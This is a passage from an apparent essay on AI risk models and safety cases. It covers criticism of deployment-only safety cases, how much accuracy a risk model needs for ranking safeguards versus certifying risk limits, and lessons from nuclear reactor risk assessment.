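Another way to justify a release is a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. Jackson and colleagues want risk models to supply some of this evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) criticises how AI researchers have adopted the idea. In other industries, engineers start a safety case early in development and revise it until they retire the system, but most researchers working on safety cases for AI have focused on whether a finished model is safe to deploy. Feakins and colleagues draw a comparison with aircraft, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, not because the test planes didn't crash. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company uses a safety case merely to justify what it has already decided.

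They also object to the suggestion that arguments about a company's organisation and training culture matter only for less capable AI. They think a safe organisation may matter more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand. If they are right, a safety case should cover upstream conditions such as deadlines and staffing as well as the AI system's behaviour. Their evidence comes from practice in other industries, and they don't show that a longer safety case would prevent more AI accidents. But their criticism suggests asking any company with a risk model which decisions the model changed. If the company built it after training the system and announcing a launch date, it may not have changed any.

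### How much accuracy each use needs

A model can be good enough for one decision but not for another. Suppose a regulator allows a system only if its chance of causing harm is below 0.009. The best estimate in the three-safeguard example is 0.0075, which is under the limit, but uncertainty about how often safeguards fail under intense racing puts the risk anywhere from 0.0017 to 0.0206. The regulator therefore can't tell whether the system meets the limit. A company choosing between the three improvements can still use the model, because the same improvement is best across that whole range.

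A missing risk also does less damage to a ranking, provided that it is the same for every option. If *A* and *B* are the estimated risks under two measures, *T* is the regulator's limit and *m* is the risk that the model leaves out, then

$$A < B \;\Rightarrow\; A + m < B + m, \qquad\text{but}\qquad A < T \;\not\Rightarrow\; A + m < T$$

With *m* = 0.005, the system's true risk is 0.0125 and it should fail, but the ranking of the measures stays the same. That ranking is reliable only if none of the measures affects the missing route. When intense racing could also lead to theft of the AI model, protecting one safeguard was no longer the best choice.

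Many current models probably give lower bounds on risk because they leave out some scenarios. A lower bound can still show that a system is too dangerous, since adding the missing scenarios would only raise the estimate. Jackson and colleagues want upper bounds and cautious assumptions for enforcing thresholds.

| Use | What the model has to get right |
|---|---|
| Finding out what people disagree about | A structure that critics can read and correct |
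| Ranking safety measures | The order of the options, under every plausible structure and set of inputs |
| Showing that a system exceeds a limit | A credible lower bound above the limit |
| Certifying that a system meets a limit | A credible upper bound below the limit, including missing routes and common causes |

No published model of AI catastrophe comes close to the last of these, and neither do the phishing network or the cyber models, despite the cyber models' better data.

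Lewis and colleagues reached a similar view of reactors. They recommended using the method to set priorities for research and inspection, but generally avoiding absolute probabilities unless there were enough data and the uncertainty could be quantified. Frank von Hippel, a member of the group, doubted that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that core melts were much rarer than experience alone had established. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission now combines the calculated probabilities with engineering judgement. AI regulators have far less data, so for now they should probably use risk models to decide what to require, then certify companies on requirements that an inspector can check directly.
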